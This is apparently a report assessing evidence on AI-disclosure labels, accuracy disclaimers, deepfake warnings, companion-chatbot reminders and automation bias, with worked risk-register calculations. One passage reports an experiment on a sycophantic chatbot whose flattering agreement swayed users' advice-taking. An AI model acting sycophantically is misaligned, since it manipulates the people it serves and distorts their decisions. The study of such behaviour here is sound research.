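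New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Under New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though once a day is enough. If the conversation continues, operators must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would never see these repeat reminders.

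### Persuasion

Knowing that AI wrote an argument does not seem to make people resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message of about 100 words supporting one of four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told another that a human policy expert had written it, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

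Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. After adjustment, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even if the true difference were −1.73 points, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect.

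The word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer label would cause. The messages were also accurate, so participants who changed their minds were not necessarily making a mistake. But inattention can't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw the AI label accepted it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found much the same for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot, and by 13.1 points among those who saw both a notice that the chatbot was an AI and the EU's label for AI-generated content. A statistical test ruled out any effect of the notice larger than 3.7 points, about 30% of the shift, and 97.8% of participants remembered the label afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion. That makes sense, because knowing that someone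 intends to persuade you is a reason to examine their arguments more closely, and knowing only that they are a machine may not be.

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a sycophantic chatbot against an unlabeled version, in an experiment with 2,610 people. A basic AI disclosure did not change any measure of how people saw the chatbot. Labels that described the sycophancy lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people.

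### Belief in text and images

Experiments on factual claims are closer to the benefits office's problem, because a claim about entitlement is either right or wrong. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether humans or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done all the work with no human supervision, not that the headline was false.

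Images produced a similar result. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had already identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, a label saying the post contained media "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, and a "false" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI disclosure with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

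To compare these effects with a risk register, a team must first convert them to relative risks. Suppose half of viewers would believe a post without a label, and strength of belief follows a bell curve. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations would leave about 44% believing it, a relative risk of 0.89. The combined label would leave about 37%, a relative risk of 0.73. Both reductions are well short of a one-level drop, which implies a relative risk of 0.54. Disclosing only that AI had made the image also had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

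Every post in that study was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which some of the claims were true. Labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts even when the claims were true. When only some images had labels, the unlabeled ones seemed more authentic.

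In a study from China, *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, four accurate and four false, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. A random selection of the posts had a red label at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5. The table, calculated from the coefficients in Lin and Zhang's statistical model, shows average ratings relative to an accurate post with the label.

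| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without the label, people rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. The label eliminated that difference. It lowered ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of false ones by about 0.71.

There are reasons to doubt that this result holds generally, though it would be alarming if it did. The researchers used only four false posts, which they chose because people in a pilot test found them hard to believe, so the ratings had plenty of room to rise. Lin and Zhang suggest that Chinese readers think more favourably of AI, though they did not compare countries. The word "detected" may also have given the impression that somebody had examined the post, but the experiment did not test this. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found lower ratings for false headlines.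 The result is still a good reason for a team not to assume that an AI label can only make people more careful.

Differences in prominence may explain some of the variation between studies. *Human or AI*, an experiment by the Canadian think tank The Dais using a mock Facebook feed, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and that full-screen labels worked best. Browser warnings that fill the window also worked better than passive ones.

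A 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, combines 60 effects from 24 publications on misinformation made with generative AI, with 33,801 participants in total. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, which summarises the meta-analysis, describes the average reduction in credibility from labels as modest. The reduction varied so widely that labels "should not be treated as reliable standalone interventions".

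Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), add in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that a badly designed label can have no effect or backfire. They report that explanations people read before they see the false content, such as how AI systems generate text and that these systems can make errors, worked more consistently than labels. They give a range of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations for the effect of these explanations.

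### Deepfake videos

Whether AI made the content should matter most for video, because a video is evidence of an event only if it is a recording of that event. An AI-generated video of a confession is no evidence of guilt, whereas a correct answer about benefits is still correct if AI wrote it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people reason this way in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their second experiment, 275 Americans saw a video of a fictional council official apparently admitting to taking a bribe. Some first read a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Others read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video of a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. The table shows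 the share of participants who believed the confession and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | Warning | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake | Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Real, with the admission obscured | None | 10.4% | Not tested |

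The specific warning had a relative risk of 0.54 in one experiment and 0.64 in the other. These are large effects for a notice, and the first would just about justify a one-level drop. But the 0.54 comes from groups of only 34 and 37 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.79. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) also found only a partial reduction, with much larger samples and a warning that also stated that the content was probably false.

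Disbelief in the warning can't account for all of the deepfake's remaining influence. Of the 47 people in the second experiment who saw either warning before the deepfake and agreed the video was fake, 44.7% still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. The official was fictional in every video, so some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, who can be guilty even though the actor took no bribe. If so, the experiment understates how well the warning would work on a video of a real person.

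When the researchers falsely warned that the genuine recording of the official was a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it also fell, by about a quarter. A platform that mislabels real videos as deepfakes could therefore help a guilty person deny what they did.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

The argument for repeated reminders is that a user who reads one notice at the start may stop thinking about it, because conversations with companion chatbots can last for hours and the chatbot has a name and a personality. If users become attached partly because they forget they are talking to an AI, a reminder should weaken the attachment. Reminders also cost operators almost nothing, and they could protect a child who doesn't know the chatbot is an AI.

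Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, dispute the case for reminding users that they are talking to an AI in a commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The State News (2026) reports that they singled out the New York and California reminder rules as a concern. Laestadius accepts that the case for reminders is intuitive but told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support this idea".

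Their main argument is that many users confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and expect it not to judge or tease them. For these users, the reminder repeats what attracted them in the first place. Reminders could also hurt. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people who get emotional support from a chatbot are saddened by knowing it is not a person. The researchers warn that in extreme cases reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. They expect reminders to be more dangerous for someone who is lonely or isolated than for someone having a less emotional chat.

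The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy lend some support to the first half of this argument. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the AI notice did not noticeably change people's warmth towards the chatbot, and the test ruled out effects larger than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. The basic disclosure on the sycophantic chatbot did not make people less likely to say they would return. But neither experiment tested repeated reminders on people already attached to a companion. The warning about distress has weaker support, because sadness about a chatbot's nature does not show that a reminder makes it worse, and one death cannot show what a reminder would have done.

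In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI measured emotional dependence in a trial of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, but they varied the use of voice and the topics of conversation, not reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and which wording is best. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have studied either question, so it is unknown whether a reminder every three hours lowers dependence, raises it or makes no difference.

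An operator should therefore not treat reminders that users are talking to an AI as a reason to lower its risk score for emotional dependence. It should also add a row to the register for the distress the reminders might cause, much as makers of medical devices must check whether a safety measure creates new risks. The law may require the reminders anyway.

### Entries that an AI disclosure can support

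An AI disclosure can earn credit for reducing the risk that people don't know they are dealing with a machine. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of people who saw an unlabelled message thought that AI had written it, so 69% were wrong or unsure. With the label, about 5% were wrong or unsure, which gives a rough relative risk of 0.08. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers counted people as accepting the label if they had not questioned the authorship before being asked. The benefit would also be smaller in absolute terms on a service that already calls itself a chatbot, because most people there already know they are dealing with AI.

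Mistaking an AI for a person can cause harm. A claimant who thinks a caseworker is typing may assume the office has looked at their file and made a decision, and may give up on a valid claim.

| Risk | Credit for an AI disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant thinks a caseworker is answering | Yes | Most people notice and accept the label; the office should check how many already know |
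| A viewer takes a fabricated video for a real event | Some, if the warning names that video | Relative risks of 0.54 and 0.64 in small experiments |
| A claimant believes a wrong answer and acts on it | No | The label is the same under every answer, and its effects on belief are small or inconsistent |
| An AI-written argument changes someone's mind | No | No detectable effect in text or in conversation |
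| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a companion | No | No trial of reminders, and a possible harm |
| A regulator fines the organisation for failing to disclose | Yes | Proof that the notice meets the legal requirements |

If 35% of the benefits office's claimants would otherwise think they were talking to a person, a relative risk of 0.08 would bring that down to about 3%, and the likelihood in that row could fall from level 3 to level 1. The row about wrong answers would keep its score of 16.

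## Accuracy disclaimers on chatbot answers

The notice in the benefits office's register is an accuracy disclaimer. Only a few experiments have compared people who saw this kind of notice with people who did not, and even fewer measured whether participants followed wrong answers.

### ChatGPT's own warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases each. For each case, the students chose between two diagnoses and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning, prominently displayed. All the students could then change their diagnosis.

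Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.)

The paper's title suggests that the warning has no effect, but the interval is too wide to establish that. Converting it back to percentages makes this easier to see:

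1. A rate of 15.3% corresponds to odds of 0.153/0.847, or about 0.181.
2. Multiplying by 0.46 gives odds of 0.083, which is a rate of about 8%.
3. Multiplying by 2.59 gives odds of 0.468, which is a rate of about 32%.

The trial's results are therefore consistent with the warning having any effect from halving to doubling how often students take the advice (relative risks of about 0.50 to 2.1). The conversion to relative risks is approximate because the researchers' model allowed for differences between students. The benefits office's 0.19 is well below that range, but the 0.54 implied by a one-level drop is just inside it.

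Switching diagnoses was also not a mistake in this trial, because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. A warning that only stopped people from following wrong advice could therefore have left the switching rate unchanged. The trial measured deference to ChatGPT, which is only part of the information needed for a risk register.

The students also deferred little to ChatGPT. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. A notice could reduce reliance much more if, as the benefits office assumed, 65 of every 100 claimants would act on a wrong answer.

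The warning may have made students think more. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). The difference could easily be due to chance, and even if it is real, the extra thought did not noticeably change their decisions.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

The experiment by Bo and colleagues, cited earlier for its reliance rates, comes closest to testing a disclaimer on wrong answers. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be bad.

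One group saw the advice with no disclaimer. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The uncertainty highlighting group saw the advice with colour on the words where the model's uncertainty was higher. The implicit answer group saw the advice without its final answer, so participants had to work out which answer it supported.

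The table shows how often people followed the advice when they had initially disagreed with it. For the jars, following the advice means moving their estimate more than halfway towards the AI's number.

| Task | Group | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | No notice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Logic | Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
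| Logic | Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |
| Jars | No notice | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars | Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Jars | Uncertainty highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Jars | Implicit answer | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

The logic questions produced the best result for an accuracy disclaimer in any of these experiments. The disclaimer cut the rate at which people followed bad advice from 56% to 44% (p = 0.05), a relative risk of 0.79. People followed good advice slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. The appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and no other intervention improved it significantly. Participants who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

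In the jar task, people shown the disclaimer followed good and bad advice less by similar amounts, and the ratio barely changed (p = 0.4). The result depends somewhat on how following is defined. When it means adopting almost exactly the AI's number, the disclaimer cut the share of people following bad advice from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02). But the share following good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, and the improvement in the ratio was still not significant.

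The logic result does not deserve much weight, because it is one of many tests. Bo and colleagues compared the disclaimer with no notice on three measures, each tested once for the logic questions and under three definitions of following the chatbot for the jars, which makes 12 tests. If the disclaimer did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The researchers followed a plan registered in advance and, as they acknowledge, did not correct for multiple tests. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the disclaimer's results is near that threshold.

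The p-values also appear to be one-sided. On the jar task, people followed good advice 80% of the time both with highlighting and with no notice, and the p-value for that comparison is 0.5. A two-sided test would give a value near 1. Two-sided tests would also roughly double the 0.05 and the 0.04. No intervention made participants' final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

The disclaimer's effect could be larger or smaller in practice than in this experiment. The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so it could work only by making them think harder. It might do more where people can look things up. On the other hand, half the participants finished in under ten minutes, and nobody saw the disclaimer day after day. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect in long-term use.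 Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more critical of it than a claimant who just asks the chatbot and reads the reply.

The highlighting group illustrates how a measure can reduce overreliance and still do harm. Suppose that following bad advice and rejecting good advice both cost 1 unit. The expected-loss formula then gives these losses per disagreement on the logic questions:

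| Group | AI wrong in 50% of disagreements | AI wrong in 5% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Disclaimer | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Implicit answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Highlighting reduced how often people followed bad advice, from 56% to 38%, but also how often they followed good advice, from 66% to 52%. If half the disputed advice is wrong, the share of cases in which people follow bad advice or reject good advice falls slightly, from 45% to 43%. If only 5% is wrong, that share rises from 35% to 48%. Highlighting therefore reduces total errors only when more than about 44% of the disputed advice is wrong, and few organisations would launch a chatbot that unreliable.

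The disclaimer does better in this table because people who saw it followed slightly more of the good advice. On the jars they followed less, and by the same calculation the disclaimer lowers the loss from about 0.41 to 0.40 when half the disputed advice is wrong but raises it from 0.22 to 0.27 when 5% is wrong. The differences in following good advice may be due to chance for both interventions, so these losses show only what could happen. Still, a team can't assume a disclaimer is harmless just because it is easy to add.

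### A chatbot tutor in a university course

Students in a real course had better reasons to care about the answer, and they could check it. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4-based chatbot tutor in a databases class at a Canadian university, where 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks towards their course grade. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations and a request to be careful.

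The students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The question had five options, any number of which could be right, and the tutor handled it badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, yet their confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

Students with the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks on average, and students without it lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Scores varied widely between students and each group had only about 100, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 0.18 marks. The disclaimer prevented an estimated two-thirds of the loss, or slightly less, but it may have prevented all of it or none.

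Students who saw the disclaimer changed slightly fewer of their answers, as expected if it made them resist bad suggestions, but the difference (1.04 on average compared with 1.26) could be chance (p = 0.19). The clearest difference was that they wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03). Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that these students were adding details and their own thoughts. Longer messages may indicate more careful use, although they didn't count towards students' marks.

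The paper's discussion says that disclaimers "improved learners' performance", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The abstract's wording, "may effectively mitigate", fits them better. The study is still useful evidence because the tutor's mistakes were real, the students could check its answers against lecture notes, and the outcome measured was a mark.

The students' comments also illustrate the difference between reducing a risk and transferring it. Several wanted citations or links to course material to make answers easier to verify. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", but the disclaimer in effect made students responsible for them.

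### Recognising false answers

A disclaimer might help people notice errors even if it doesn't change their decisions, so experiments that only ask people what they think of an answer are also relevant. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six of the answers were correct. The researchers had prompted the model to put subtle fabrications in another six and blatant ones in the remaining six. In one example, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle fabrication gave it as pale violet and the blatant one as brilliant neon green.

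About half the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The table shows how often people rated a false answer as inaccurate.

| Type of false answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Blatant | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Picking ratings at random would have scored 40%, so even with the warning, participants did worse than chance at spotting subtle inventions. If the bad outcome is failing to rate a false answer as inaccurate, the warning's relative risk is 0.91 for subtle inventions and 0.83 for blatant ones.

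More encouragingly, the warning did not lower people's ratings of correct answers, so a broad warning evidently need not make people distrust everything. By contrast, the general warning about false news that Clayton and colleagues tested did lower belief in true headlines. The chatbot warning may have avoided this because participants had enough general knowledge to tell some of the answers apart, and the warning prompted them to use it. Claimants asking about savings limits may not have that knowledge.

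The experiment probably overstates the warning's effect. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and the researchers asked for an accuracy rating after every one, so participants had good reason to look for errors. The warning also changed participants' behaviour less than their ratings. Those who saw it clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but they were no less likely to like or share them. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people like and share things for reasons other than accuracy.

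*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's warning on a different kind of error, a one-sided persuasive article. The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. Most groups read an article of about 530 words arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One of those groups then read the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Participants rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject, such as that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society.

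The article influenced people's views, and the disclaimer made no detectable difference to that influence (p = 0.638). Unlike Kıyak and colleagues, the researchers also measured how strongly the data supported the absence of an effect. Their Bayes factor of 5.78 means the results were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer did nothing as they were under the kind of effect the test assumed. By convention this is moderate evidence. It supports "no effect" more strongly than a large p-value alone would, but it is well short of proof.

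A longer text did not do much better. Before reading the article, another group read 174 words on how AI systems pick up human biases and invent facts. This lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but not the article's influence on them. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these readers became warier but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument. A claimant who distrusts the chatbot but doesn't know the rules has much the same problem.

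In a second experiment, with 620 people, some read a note after the article saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and briefly summarising the main criticisms. The note did reduce the article's influence (p = 0.008), but only people who also read a longer version of the passage about AI ended up with views indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments. An organisation can write such a note only once it knows a particular answer is wrong, and by then it could usually correct the answer.

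### Trust in the chatbot

Several recent studies of disclaimers measured little besides people's trust in the chatbot, which is a poor proxy for how much they rely on its answers. In one online experiment, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

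The sample gave a 92% chance of detecting the smallest effect that the researchers considered meaningful, so its size probably does not explain the lack of a detected effect. Inattention might, because 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had seen information on the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. Everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. The experiment is evidence that a disclaimer may not register with people, but it did not test whether they would have followed a wrong answer.

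*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning does more than a single line. It showed 384 Americans a series of cards explaining the risks of language models, with examples, and made them wait five seconds on each card. Another 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. Both groups then looked at the same five conversations about health.

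Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 with the single line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. But people who had seen the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use a language model (3.85 compared with 3.97), although Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to help with that decision. The study had no group without a notice, so it can't show whether the single line lowered trust. It also did not test whether people followed bad advice. Teams are unlikely to make people read several screens of risk cards before asking a question about housing benefit.

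Asking people how much a disclaimer influenced them is even less informative. In a small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 participants rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer and 3.12 for texts that had no disclaimer. The paper's subtitle attributes overconfidence to AI disclaimers, but where the disclaimer appeared had no significant effect on the ratings, and the evidence for the idea is mostly a few written comments.

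### How to read the null results

Several of these experiments found no significant difference. The disclaimer may not have worked, but a study can also find no difference because it had too few participants or measured an outcome that had no room to improve. The trial with medical students has both problems, while the experiment on the economics article gives stronger evidence that its disclaimer had no effect.

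People in the comparison group may also have known the warning. Anyone who had used ChatGPT before one of these experiments had probably seen a similar line, and that knowledge would have had some effect on how they treated advice with ChatGPT's name on it. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of showing the warning again, not the effect of people knowing that chatbots make mistakes. A team adding a notice to a new service needs the first estimate, because its users arrive with the same knowledge.

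Where the researchers reported rates, the results are easier to compare as relative risks:

| Experiment | Outcome | Relative risk with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues, ambiguous diagnoses | Changed diagnosis to match the AI | 1.04 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Followed bad advice | 0.79 |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Moved more than halfway to bad advice | 0.87 |
| Nahar and colleagues, subtle inventions | Failed to rate the answer inaccurate | 0.91 |
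| Nahar and colleagues, blatant inventions | Failed to rate the answer inaccurate | 0.83 |

None of these is close to the 0.54 implied by a one-level drop, and all are far from 0.19. Each figure is also very uncertain. A reasonable guess from the design is that about 90 answers in each group on the logic questions followed a disagreement with bad advice. In that case, the interval around 0.79 runs from roughly 0.6 to slightly above 1, so the most favourable experiment is compatible with either a worthwhile reduction or none.

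These experiments may understate what disclaimers do in real use. Participants had little at stake, and in the most informative experiment they were not supposed to check anything. A claimant who has rent to pay and a link to the official page has both a reason and a way to check. Participants in the classroom experiment also had both, and it produced the largest apparent benefit, though the result was not statistically significant. This is a good reason to test disclaimers on real services, but a weaker reason to expect a large effect there, because the experiments also gave disclaimers advantages they would not have on a real service. Participants saw the disclaimer for the first time in that setting, usually beside the answer, and the researchers then asked them to decide again or judge the answer's accuracy, which nobody asks claimants to do.

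Blanchard and colleagues reached a similar view in their review, describing general warnings about hallucinations as among the easiest measures for organisations to deploy, but with the "weakest and most mixed effects" in the studies they reviewed. That verdict adds little to the evidence above, because only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning or disclaimer, and this section has already covered all three (the studies with the medical students, the logic questions and jars, and the economics article). The review is still useful for comparing warnings with other measures. For instance, descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail improved people's ability to find its errors across three kinds of task.

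### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is Charlotin's database, which listed 1,434 legal cases in May 2026. Many of the people involved had presumably used a chatbot that displayed a warning, so a critic of disclaimers might count every case as a failure of those warnings.

However, the count can't measure a disclaimer's effect because it has no denominator. A researcher would need to compare the rate of false citations in filings that people prepared with a warning on the screen to the rate in similar filings prepared without one. Filings prepared without a warning would be hard to find because most popular chatbots have one.

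The database also omits cases where a warning worked, because if a lawyer reads the warning, looks up a false citation and deletes it, the citation never reaches a court. The database would list the same 1,434 cases whether warnings had prevented no false citations or 90% of them, which would be another 12,906 cases.

Growth in the count doesn't show whether AI-assisted filings are becoming riskier, either. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year and 1% contain a false citation. The next year they prepare 400,000, and 0.5% contain one. The number of filings with false citations doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, although the risk per filing has halved. The count could also rise because judges and opposing lawyers learn to look for false citations.

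Blanchard and colleagues conclude from such databases that warnings may not be enough where checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip.

### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

Some disclaimers are part of the answer, as when a model responds to a question about chest pain and adds that it is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that language models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to medical questions in 2022, but in only 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

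The researchers counted disclaimers, not what readers did, so these figures don't show that patients came to more harm. The researchers recommend making medical disclaimers a compulsory safety feature, but someone who thinks disclaimers achieve little could consider the same decline a minor loss. None of the experiments on accuracy disclaimers tested a medical disclaimer on patients who were given wrong answers, so they can't settle that disagreement.

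The decline matters for a risk register because a developer can remove this mitigation without any action by the deploying organisation. A clinic that built a service on a 2022 model might have written "the model tells users to consult a doctor" in its register. That entry would have been false for roughly three answers in four in 2022, and by 2025, after routine updates to newer models, it could have been false for about 99 in 100.

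The share of answers with a disclaimer also limits how much harm disclaimers can prevent. Let *c* be that share, and *r* the relative risk for people who see the disclaimer. If harmful answers are as likely as other answers to have one, the relative risk across all users is 1 − *c*(1 − *r*). Using the relative risk of 0.79 from the logic questions, this is about 0.94 with the 2022 share and 0.998 with the 2025 share. Even if every disclaimer had worked perfectly, the 2022 figure would have been 0.74, which is still too small a reduction to lower the risk by one level.

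The benefits office prints the warning under each answer itself, so a model update can't remove it. If the office relied on the model to write the warning, as Bo, Kumar and colleagues did with their tutor, it would have to count how many answers contained one and recount after every update.

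## Measures against automation bias

An organisation can do more for its own staff than show them a disclaimer. If caseworkers approve the benefits chatbot's answers before claimants see them, the office can train those caseworkers and redesign their screens. It has to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves an answer with the wrong savings limit. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when an answer leaves out a benefit the claimant could get and the caseworker doesn't notice.

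Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both kinds of error in 80 students doing a simulated flying task. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with it missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 among students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. Over the whole session, students with the aid still responded correctly more often (89% compared with 84%), because the aid was usually right.

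These students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate, and on average they guessed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. This is a problem for any measure that works by convincing people that a machine makes mistakes, because these students already believed that it did.

### Telling reviewers to be careful

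An instruction to check should help if reviewers forget to check or think that checking is optional. Skitka tested this on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000). Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The researchers also told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

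The word "Verify" made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Neither did a second crew member, a result relevant to any organisation that plans to add a second reviewer. Participants who had to check followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those who could check but didn't have to, a difference that may be due to chance. The lesson about errors lowered the figure to 2.6 but had no detectable effect on omission errors, where there is no wrong instruction to prompt an alert person to check.

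In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means "eliminated", but a lesson that removes a third of commission errors would still deserve some credit in a risk register. It may not remove a third of a caseworker's errors, because the students heard the lesson just before a single session, and the phishing trials found little benefit from courses that employees had taken earlier.

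### Training and experience

Longer training should teach people a system's weaknesses and give them practice in spotting its errors. Experience in the job could also help, because an expert is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

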